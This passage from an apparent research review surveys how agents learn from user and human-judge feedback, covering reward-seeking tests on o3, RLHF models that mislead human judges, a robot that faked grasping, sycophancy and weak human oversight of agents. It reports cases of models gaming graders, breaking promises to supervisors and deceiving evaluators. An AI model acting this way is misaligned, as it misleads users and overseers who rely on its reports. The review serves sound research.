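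The therapy and political settings show another weakness of filtering. The filter recognised and removed most of the harmful replies, so the agent trained only on borderline ones that got through. It still ended up writing replies that the same filter would reject. Apparently, training on replies that are only slightly too encouraging can lead an agent to write far more encouraging ones.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) later also used therapy and political-question settings with gameable users. It found that safety training could lessen or worsen harmful behaviour, depending on the design of the environment.

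### Acting on beliefs about the grader

An agent might learn that a certain kind of reply is rewarded, or it might learn to work out what its judge wants. Williams and colleagues tried to tell which their agents had learned by reading the reasoning they wrote in a hidden scratchpad. This didn't settle the question, because the reasoning nearly always defended the harmful advice as good for the user, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

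*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for reward-seeking, meaning behaviour that depends on what a model believes about its grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, changed those beliefs and measured whether the model's behaviour followed, so the test does not rely on written reasoning. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, because a model can repeat a learned trick out of habit without representing the grader at all. In an example from their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata describes a grader that rewards even ones. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training answers 4.

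A model may disbelieve a statement about its grader in a prompt, or recognise it as a test. Højmark and colleagues therefore fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described the grader's preferences as established fact. A model that adopts a coding style after learning that the grader likes it may have inferred that users like it too, so the documents attributed the opposite preference to either users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. They trained a second copy of the model with the two preferences swapped.

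Write $R$ for the share of answers that have some feature $f$, such as double quotation marks in code. $G$ stands for the grader, $D$ for the other party, and the subscripts for what each prefers. The measure is

$$\text{grader gap}=R(G_f,\,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},\,D_f)$$

A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that always follows the other party has a gap of −100. To check the measure, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right party every time. But on three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

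They then measured two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. For gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, the average gap for one coding style was 86 points in the trained version, compared with 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, it was 15 points, compared with 2 in the original.

The main test used versions of o3 saved during a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader gap grew during training, while the gaps between other parties changed much less. In an honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

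| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports, showed a similar pattern. This is partly good news for recalibration, since the late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. But the good behaviour depended on that belief and might not last where the model expects a different grader or no grader. The trend comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks. The documents also described automatic code graders, so the study doesn't show how strongly models respond to beliefs about a reward model fitted to human feedback.

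### Who should decide what an agent learns

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) compared several ways for an agent to learn from its users' reactions, across 127 runs that each simulated between about two weeks and a year. The agents were versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Each simulated day, an agent attempted 30 tasks and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge chose which attempts to accept, and overnight training made the agent more likely to repeat the accepted ones.

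Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent searches for a product that matches a request and buys it. Kongsilp tested the agents on 50 other requests and scored them out of 100. Nearly all the improvement came from learning to finish a purchase. At first, the agent bought something in 19% of the test tasks, and those purchases scored 67 on average, or about 13 across all tasks. After two weeks of learning from true outcomes, it bought something in 99% of them, with an average score of 63 per purchase, or about 62 across all tasks. Agents whose training failed stopped buying almost entirely.

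| Judge | Evidence the judge uses | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The shop's own score | 62–63 |
| Stated verdict | The type of reaction the simulated user chose, read without error | 42 |
| The agent itself | Its own steps and purchase | 27 |
| The agent itself, with feedback | Its own steps, its purchase and the user's words | 15–23 |
| Frozen reader, version 1 | The request and the user's reaction | 40 |
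| Frozen reader, version 2 | The same | 23 |
| Frozen reader, version 3 | The same | 45 |
| No learning | None | 14 |

The scores are not perfectly comparable. The simulated user was more realistic for versions 2 and 3 of the reader, and could be vague, or polite about a failure. With every judge except the true outcome, the agent also got a second try at failed tasks and extra training on pairs of attempts.

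Agents that judged their own performance improved quickly and then declined. For a year, Kongsilp followed five such agents that also received the user's words. Their scores peaked at about 52 on day 6, were back near their starting level by day 14, and averaged 5 at the end of the year, when an agent that learned from true outcomes still scored 61. Changing how the agent stored new learning did not stop the decline, even with designs meant to protect old skills.

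### A frozen reader that can abstain

When an agent judges its own work, each night's training also changes the judge. Bad training can then make the agent both repeat a mistake and approve of it. Kongsilp instead used a second small model to read the user's reaction, and kept its parameters fixed during a run. This model sees the request, what the user did next and what the user said, but nothing that the agent did. The agent therefore can't retrain it or persuade it that a mistake was correct. Version 1 read 82.6% of a fixed set of reactions correctly on the first day and 82.8% on day 14.

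Freezing protects the reader, but an agent could still get a good verdict by talking a user into praising poor work. The learning could therefore remain riggable in the sense defined earlier. The WebShop runs could not reveal this, because the simulation generated the user's reaction only from the outcome, a persona and chance.

The reader scores each attempt 100 (exactly right), 80 (acceptable), 20 (partly wrong) or 0 (wrong). There is no middle score, so it abstains when the user's reaction is unclear. It also abstains when its confidence falls below a set threshold. The agent learns nothing from an attempt on which the reader abstains. Praise such as "Perfect" makes the attempt a lesson, silence has no effect, and a correction such as "I said size 9" prompts a second try.

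Version 2 of the reader abstained too rarely. In one case, a user wanted loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the agent bought nothing. The user warmly thanked it for trying and left, and the reader scored the reaction 100 with 92% confidence. Three of the five agents that used this version each learned from one to three cases like this on the first night. By the next day their scores had fallen to between 0 and 3, and they never recovered. The other two agents reached scores of 55 and 57.

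Version 3 first checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and scores it only if it is. Kongsilp compared the two versions on reactions recorded in the earlier runs. The share of polite exits and complaints that the reader mistook for success fell from 15.8% to 1.0%. The share of plain acceptances it counted as success also fell, from 70% to 59%. The comparison favours version 3, because Kongsilp designed it after seeing the failure and its labelling guide included an almost identical example. Even so, one of version 3's five agents collapsed after learning from a single polite exit on the first night.

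Accepting even 1% of failures can matter early on, when most attempts fail. Suppose an agent succeeds at 5 of 30 tasks, and the reader accepts 12% of successes and 1% of failures. On average it accepts 0.6 successes and 0.25 failures, so 29% of the lessons are bad. Once the agent succeeds at 25 of 30 tasks, the same reader accepts 3 successes and 0.05 failures, and fewer than 2% of the lessons are bad. A developer could reduce this early risk by using verified outcomes for the first few nights.

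### Why clean lessons were not enough

Four of the five agents that used version 3 scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the agents that learned from true outcomes. Their scores then fell steadily, to 36–44 by day 30 and 9–22 by day 60, although only 2–10% of their lessons were failures. Because the reader often abstained, they took in about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 for the agents that learned from true outcomes.

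Kongsilp did not establish why the gains faded. Having few lessons can't fully explain this over short periods, because agents using version 1 held their gains for two weeks with at most seven lessons in total. Another possible cause is that the agent may have trained too long on a few old attempts. Each night's training used the most recent 40 to 50 lessons. At 20 lessons a day, a lesson stays in that set for about two nights, but at two a day it stays for more than three weeks. Giving an agent only two verified lessons a day would show whether the small number of lessons was the cause.

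Runs with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to end with lower scores. Across 97 two-week runs, the rank correlation between this share and the final score was −0.81, where −1 would mean that a run with a smaller share always finished higher. Excluding the agents that learned from true outcomes, it was −0.61. Part of this correlation is circular, because an agent that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from.

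The first night provides better evidence because all the agents started at about the same level. Of the 20 agents that used a frozen reader on WebShop, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it had never learned anything.

### Thanks from users who cannot check the result

Even a reader that interpreted feedback perfectly would still depend on what the user knows. Kongsilp tested this with τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service for airlines, shops and phone companies. The customer sees the conversation but not the database that records whether the agent completed the request. In one case, a customer asked the agent to cancel all upcoming flights, and the agent failed to do so. The customer called the result perfect, and the reader correctly took this as praise.

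Over 30 days, 80% of the attempts the reader accepted were failures that customers had thanked the agent for. The table gives the share of test tasks the agents completed, averaged over three runs each.

| Model and judge | Lessons from successful attempts | Tasks completed on day 0 | Tasks completed on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, true outcome | 100% | 23% | 13% |
| 1.7 billion parameters, frozen reader | 20% | 23% | 4% |
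| 0.6 billion parameters, true outcome | 100% | 21% | 13% |
| 0.6 billion parameters, frozen reader | 20% | 21% | 15% |

The larger model clearly did badly with the reader, but overall scores fell even with true outcomes. About three quarters of the correct lessons came from airline tasks, where the agents succeeded most often. The larger model improved at airline tasks and got worse at phone support, which it never practised. With only three runs per row, the difference between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The high proportion of failures for which simulated users thanked the agent is firmer evidence, so a developer who recalibrates from such thanks needs a separate check on whether the agent did the job.

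### Stretching one piece of feedback

Tan and colleagues also had little feedback to work with. Their agent repeats tasks when idle and grades the extra attempts itself, and in these experiments it made seven per task. A frozen copy of the original model wrote the rubric and scored each attempt three times, and the median score became the reward. Training the agent does not change the grader, just as training does not change Kongsilp's reader.

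More attempts make it more likely that one of them is good, but the grader may pick the wrong one. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, a single attempt is worth 0.5 on average and the best of seven is worth 0.8. If no score is off by more than $\epsilon$, the highest-scored attempt is at most $2\epsilon$ worse than the best one. The extra attempts therefore help on average if $\epsilon$ is below 0.15. An error that raises every score equally doesn't matter, since it leaves the ranking unchanged.

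The grader's scores tended to be higher than the true ones, so the researchers left the user's own score out of the comparison. Otherwise, an attempt that the user had scored 0.5 would look worse than an equally good one that the grader had scored 0.7.

The experiments used Gemma4-E4B-IT, a small Google model, with streams of 1,800 research tasks and 2,000 office tasks. On new research tasks, the agent then scored 41.2 with the method, 37.0 with ordinary reinforcement learning on the single attempt, and 21.3 without learning. The corresponding scores on new office tasks were 46.8, 44.5 and 40.2.

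In a shorter test of 20 training steps, the agent did better than one whose rubrics came from the task description alone, even when 80% of the feedback was misleading. This suggests that some of the benefit comes from letting the grader see a real attempt, whatever the user thought of it. But the simulated user graded finished files against a hidden rubric. It did not react like a customer who is polite, poorly informed or open to persuasion, so the results do not show how the method would handle users who thank the agent for failed work. If a rubric were based on such thanks, the same mistake could affect the grading of seven more attempts.

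### How closely simulated users resemble people

Simulated users are easier to please than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models playing the user with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The models were too cooperative, too similar to one another in style, and rarely frustrated or ambiguous, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The models also gave more positive feedback than people did.

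Simulated users also behave differently from real ones in other ways. Real users in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, averaged 4.3 turns of 113 words each, according to *Controllable User Simulation* (2026). Models given a persona or scenario to act out, with no limit on length, took 6.5 to 8.6 turns of 68 to 88 words each. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and found that they missed some common behaviours and invented others.

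A language model played Kongsilp's customer-service users, so real customers might thank an agent for fewer failures than the 80% figure implies. Kongsilp also found few polite complaints and sarcastic replies in recorded conversations, and had a model write thousands more to train the reader. The shop's simulated user may therefore have produced such reactions more often than people do.

The main finding of Williams and colleagues depends less on the average user, because it needs only a small minority who reward harm and some clue that identifies them. However, their simulated users rated every reply, while real users seldom rate anything. If users reacted to 0.1% of messages, the rate for hearts on Meta's assistant, and the 2% of users who reward harm reacted as often as everyone else, a million messages would yield about 20 reactions from that 2%, and a billion would yield about 20,000.

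## Experiments with human judges

Simulations show what an agent learns from mistaken feedback, but measuring how often people make mistakes requires experiments with people. If judges consistently overlook something, a reward model trained on their feedback won't learn to account for it.

### Short clips and a hand that seemed to grasp

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave contractors a very easy judging task. The contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better one, taking three to five seconds on average. With 700 choices per task, the robots learned nearly as well as they did from the true reward. In the Atari games, 5,500 human choices often trained an agent about as well as 3,300 choices by a program that used the game's score.

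The researchers also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. The labels came from the game's real score, so human error did not cause this. An untrained agent presumably loses many points and wins few, so a reward model can learn little about winning from its early play and needs comparisons from later play.

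OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. This is an early case of deceptive inflation. Fresh comparisons alone would not have fixed the problem. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

### Wrong answers that convince people

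Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training produces the same effect in language models. They trained small models (about 7 billion parameters) on two tasks. In one, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether the output came from before or after RLHF.

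| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model fitted to public chatbot comparisons | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model fitted to judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers hardly changed. The last two columns cover only questions that both versions got wrong, so the rise can't come from the model failing different questions.

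After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so judges relied on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. Judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not putting in less effort. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on true correctness instead, it improved at the task and misled people far less often.

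The programming result is weaker evidence about reward models because its reward came from two simple tests, which the researchers chose to imitate the judges. The tests matched human verdicts almost as well as one person's verdicts matched another's. In the second row, the problem occurred even though the people whose judgements trained the reward model had no time limit.

### Checking the work of current agents

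Newer agents edit files and browse websites themselves, so people have to inspect work they did not follow. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to oversee a coding agent on short Python tasks. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the checks provided but contained a planted defect. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that those checks covered only basic functions.

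Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did more than run the required checks in 65 cases, but they produced evidence of the defect in only 35 and misread it in five of those.

In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily show this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. People therefore needed to know what might be wrong before checking could help. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so a developer recruiting judges should look for skill at the task itself.

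Participants fixed 28% of defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. Practice may explain some of the improvement. Vigilance also seemed to fade quickly. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people, but it fits with longer-term findings. *Waypoint* (2026), a paper on planning with coding agents, cites a study that linked repeated exposure to agents' code changes with more approvals and fewer comments. Feedback may therefore become less critical as an agent becomes more reliable, which would make its remaining errors harder to learn from.

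Better displays have not solved the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 finished answers were wrong, most often because the agent had guessed the price of a child's ticket when it could not find it. Only half of the people whose answers used the guessed price noticed.

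The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, each linked to the relevant screenshot. People who spotted a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with this interface, compared with 271 with the ordinary display. Overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, a difference easily explained by chance. The reported averages imply that people accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the whole gain came from rejecting two fewer correct answers. When people accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new interface (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6), so a developer who gave more weight to confident judgements would have made the reward model worse.

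People can judge long runs consistently if they go through them step by step. For *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), annotators labelled every step of 2,620 runs by current agents, in a benchmark with runs of 20 to 200 steps. Their agreement was 0.77 on whether a run had failed and 0.73 on where it first went wrong, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement doesn't prove that they were right, and few users would do this much work. Software can't yet do this work for them. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), existing automatic methods found the critical error in 35–50% of short runs but fewer than 15% of long ones, and the paper's own method found it in just over 20% of the longest.

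### Preference for sycophantic answers

People can also read an answer in full and still reward the wrong quality. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes three preregistered experiments on this with 2,405 people. It also reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than other people did.

Their 2025 preprint describes two experiments. In one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic one rated its answers about 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also rated themselves as more in the right, by about 1 point on a 7-point scale, and were half a point less willing to repair the relationship. The results were similar when 804 other people read a single reply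 to an invented conflict.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

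Training can turn this moderate preference into nearly uniform behaviour, even though 45% of the people chose another style. Suppose a reward model fits these choices exactly, and the other two styles split the remaining votes equally. The sycophantic style scores 0.88 above each of them. If the agent used all three styles equally often before training, the solution for the trained agent raises the sycophantic share to 74% with a KL coefficient of $\beta=0.5$, and to 98% with $\beta=0.2$.

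In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an "objective" chatbot lower for respect and satisfaction than an ordinary one or either of two sycophantic ones. But the ordinary chatbot's ratings did not differ significantly from those of the sycophantic versions, and it had the highest average scores for satisfaction (4.41, against 3.76 for the objective one) and trust. People may have disliked the objective chatbot's manner more than they enjoyed flattery. If so, developers could reduce sycophancy without losing approval, provided the agent stays considerate when it disagrees.

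### Judging after the consequences

A person who rates advice straight away has to predict how it will turn out, and the agent's own words affect that prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose asking for the rating after the person has seen the outcome, or a simulation of it. Write $z$ for the user's state of mind after the conversation, $s$ for the facts about the world, and $U(s,z)$ for the value of what the user goes on to do. The two kinds of rating then estimate different averages:

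$$V_{\text{immediate}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\left[U(s,z)\right],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p}\left[U(s,z)\right]$$

Here $b(\cdot\mid z)$ represents the user's beliefs about the world, and the agent can distort these beliefs. The distribution $p$ comes from a simulator that does not read the conversation, so the agent can't improve it by lying. The agent still affects $U$, because its advice changes what the user does.

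Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. Liang and colleagues score an unsuitable purchase as −1, no purchase as 0, and the cheapest suitable purchase as 1. If the agent falsely claims that a set has 8K, the customer buys it expecting a 1, while an honest answer leads to no purchase and a 0, so immediate ratings favor the lie. Once the customer learns that the set lacks 8K, the lie scores −1, which is lower than the 0 for the honest answer.

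Liang and colleagues trained one shopping assistant on immediate ratings and another on hindsight ratings. They then recruited 200 people, gave each a product requirement and randomly assigned them to one of the assistants. Participants rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy a product. Those who bought one then learned whether it met the requirement, gave a second rating and chose whether to return the product.

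| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate satisfaction (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction in hindsight (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from decisions to return the item | 64% | 23% |

The gains are large, with almost no loss in immediate satisfaction. A developer who compared the assistants only on immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better one. However, all the training labels came from a large language model that simulated both the users and the outcomes. The experiment shows that people were better off with the resulting assistant, but it does not show that training on people's own hindsight ratings would work equally well. The shop was also a simple case, with prewritten replies and a single requirement that the researchers could check immediately.

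Hindsight would help with failures like the ones simulated customers thanked an agent for, as long as people later learned the outcome. It helps less when there is no outcome to see. In the shopping study, people who didn't buy anything got no further information, so they wouldn't blame an assistant that wrongly talked them out of a good purchase. Hindsight also doesn't help if the agent has changed what the person wants, as with Bob and the conspiracy theories.

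### Breaking a task into smaller decisions

In another approach, people make easier judgements before the agent does the work. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), by Zhou, Xi and colleagues, describes a system that helps a non-expert specify a website. The system divides the project into a tree of topics, such as page layout or business rules, and asks multiple-choice or ranking questions about each. Users can also answer that they don't care or don't know. The system revises the remaining questions based on each answer and finally writes a requirements document.

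The table shows the average share of requirements in a hidden target document that the finished document met, across 37 test projects.

| Model writing the document | No questions | Ordinary dialogue | Small decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The paper's headline gain of 54% compares the last two figures for Gemini. Ordinary dialogue had made Gemini's document worse than asking no questions at all. Compared with asking no questions, the gain is 19% for Gemini and under 4% for Claude.

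The language model DeepSeek-R1, which had access to the target document, simulated all the users in this table. Zhou and colleagues tested the question system with only one real user, a hired non-expert, on ten projects. That person's documents also improved as they answered more questions, but the test included no comparison with ordinary dialogue. The person also worked from given requirements, so the test did not show whether the questions help people discover what they want.

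Zhou and colleagues also trained the questioning agent to reduce the share of "don't care" answers from simulated users. Its average score rose only from 0.527 to 0.536, or to 0.559 when the reward included comparisons with the target document. An agent could also reduce the share of "don't care" answers by asking about things everyone has an opinion on, whether or not the answers matter.

### Whether slower judgements are worth their cost

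Human time was already a large expense in 2017. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training an Atari agent cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labelling at the US minimum wage, even though each choice took only seconds. Checking an agent's work takes far longer. In Dissanayake's study, people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect, including the repair, and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't.

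If careful judging takes twice as long, the same budget buys half as many judgements. The loss may be small. Under the $\sqrt{\log M}$ pattern that Aouad and colleagues found, going from 20,000 comparisons to 10,000 would lower the best achievable true score by only about 4%. But collecting more quick judgements doesn't correct a mistake that they all share. Slower judging is therefore worthwhile if it removes shared mistakes, which extra time alone does not guarantee. Wen's judges tried harder and were still misled more often, and people using the interface that listed requirements accepted just as many wrong answers. Hindsight has the strongest measured benefit of the methods here because it gives people information they lacked.

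Waiting for real outcomes also delays feedback. A company that updates its agent every few hours, as Cursor does, can't wait weeks to learn whether accepted code caused trouble, and judgements that arrive late apply to an older version of the agent. Simulated outcomes avoid the wait, but their accuracy depends on the simulator. Using real outcomes is most practical when they arrive quickly, as when a test fails or a customer returns a product.

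Developers could also have experts recheck a random sample of approved work, rather than replace every quick rating, and use the results to correct the reward model where quick approval is least reliable. If 30 of 100 approved items were wrong, the true error rate would probably be between about 21% and 39%. At 10.8 minutes each, those 100 checks would take 18 hours, though long agent runs would take much longer to check.

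## What users' reactions in recorded conversations reveal

Recorded conversations contain reactions that nobody asked for from people doing their own tasks, whereas people in experiments know they are judging an agent. Most research on these conversations uses two public collections. WildChat contains conversations with OpenAI's GPT models, which people could use for free if they agreed to share the logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 models, and many of its users came to test the models rather than to get work done.

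### From a follow-up message to a training label

A user's second message often judges the answer to the first. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) sorted these judgements into five types in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*.

| Type | Example | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The user asks the same thing again in other words | The next answer is probably better than the first, so the two form a comparison |
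| Correction | "No, I wanted..." | The first answer is a bad example, and the message explains the fault |
| Rejection | "That's incorrect" | The first answer is a bad example |
| Request for clarification | The user asks for a detail that the answer should have included | The first answer is a mildly bad example |
| Praise | "Thank you!" | The first answer is a good example |

One of the researchers read 223 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of them. Only nine were praise. The team then had a language model, Mixtral, label the whole collection. In the 223 conversations the researcher had read, Mixtral flagged 134 passages as feedback, 58 of them correctly. Many of its errors were debatable, such as a question that could be a complaint about a missing detail or a new request. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, wrote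 a better prompt for GPT-4o-mini, but the model still sorted only 55% of follow-ups correctly into praise, complaint or neither.

Estimates of how common feedback is depend heavily on the definition. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counted as feedback any message that refined the previous request. It reported that about 36% of follow-ups in WildChat were new attempts with feedback and just under 2% were praise. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) required explicit evidence and reported 17% negative, 1% positive and 82% neutral. Praise is rare under both definitions, probably because thanking an agent, unlike correcting it, doesn't get the user a better answer.

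### A reward model fitted to chat logs

Peng and colleagues used WildChat to train a reward model, WildReward, without any human comparisons of answers. The open model gpt-oss-120b read each answer with the user's next message and classified the reaction as rejection, correction of an error, neutral, positive engagement or satisfaction. The researchers discarded the neutral cases, which left 186,000 instances, and gave the other four classes scores from 1 to 4.

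The WildReward paper also relabels about 12,000 neutral messages as positive because the user had reacted well to a nearby answer on the same topic, and corrects 572 labels where a user had complained about a justified refusal. Those 572 labels made up only 0.3% of the data, but correcting them raised the smaller WildReward model's accuracy from 29% to 90% on tests that called for a refusal. It also lowered accuracy on harmless requests from 97% to 72%.

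The four scores have an order, but the steps between them may not be equal. WildReward therefore uses ordinal regression, in which the model learns the probability that the reaction $y$ to an answer is better than 1, better than 2 and better than 3. Its score for an answer in context $x$ is

$$R(x)=1+\sum_{k=1}^{3}P(y>k\mid x)$$

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, this score can be interpreted on its own, so developers can compare answers to different prompts.

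The table compares the 8-billion-parameter version with the best of eight conventional reward models on each benchmark. The figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | WildReward | Best conventional model |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4 | 80.0 |
| RM-Bench, hard (style favours the wrong answer) | 69.7 | 62.8 |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.5 | 64.6 |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6 | 64.4 |
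| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 70.2 |

WildReward does best where a polished answer is wrong, which fits the idea that users complain when such an answer fails them. However, part of its success may come from its base model, Qwen3, which is newer than those of competing reward models. Some of the labels also reflect a language model's opinion rather than the user's, because the labelling prompt allowed gpt-oss-120b to judge the answer itself when the user's message was unclear.

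Peng and colleagues tested calibration by converting score margins into confidence levels and comparing these with accuracy on RM-Bench. Confidence differed from accuracy by an average of 2.76 percentage points for WildReward and 8.81 for ArmoRM, a conventional reward model. This is a good result for choosing between two benchmark answers, but it doesn't show that the scores match how users react to a newly trained agent.

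More varied users also helped. WildReward was more accurate when the same amount of data came from ten times as many people. Jin and colleagues found the same when they trained an agent on conversations from 1,268 users instead of 10.

Finally, the researchers used WildReward to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose average score on six benchmarks was 58.1 before training. Training on answers collected beforehand raised the average to only 58.6. When the agent wrote new answers throughout training and WildReward scored them, the average reached 62.6, compared with 60.4 for the same procedure with ArmoRM. On-policy data clearly helped, but the researchers completed only half of a recalibration loop because they never collected reactions to the new agent or refitted WildReward.

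### Learning from the words of a complaint

A score from 1 to 4 discards most of what a user wrote. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, keep the words and do without a reward model. They show the agent the user's follow-up $o$ and ask how likely it would now be to write each token (word or part of a word) $y_i$ of its earlier answer to $x$. The training signal is

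$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the answer up to that point. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet", and objects that they wanted only one word. If the probability of continuing after "YES" falls from 0.6 to 0.15 once the agent has seen the objection, the signal is log 0.25, or about −1.4, and training discourages the extra words. An unrelated follow-up hardly changes the probabilities, so it has little effect.

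The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, the roughly 3% of WildChat with signs of feedback. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score on hard maths and coding prompts rose from 14.0 to 15.5. Training on 14,000 random WildChat conversations instead had little effect, with results of 50.7% and 13.4.

The agent being trained also interprets the feedback, so its interpretation can change as it learns. Kongsilp's frozen reader avoids this problem. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish a helpful correction from a user's attempt to steer the agent towards unsafe behaviour.

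Jin and colleagues instead had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrite answers based on users' follow-ups, then trained it to prefer the rewrites. OpenAI's o3 compared Llama's answers with ChatGPT's original answers to requests from 100 users. Training raised Llama's win rate from 32.5% to 52.0%. Training on rewrites made without the feedback raised it to 46.3%, so about 70% of the gain did not depend on what users had said. In a test with ten people, the model trained with feedback beat the original Llama 72.6% of the time.

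### Noise or information?

Liu and colleagues argue that users' reactions in recorded conversations are a noisy basis for training. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, they found that some users praised a model for complying with a harmful request to encourage it to continue. Some real users therefore reward harmful answers, as Williams and colleagues assumed in their simulations.

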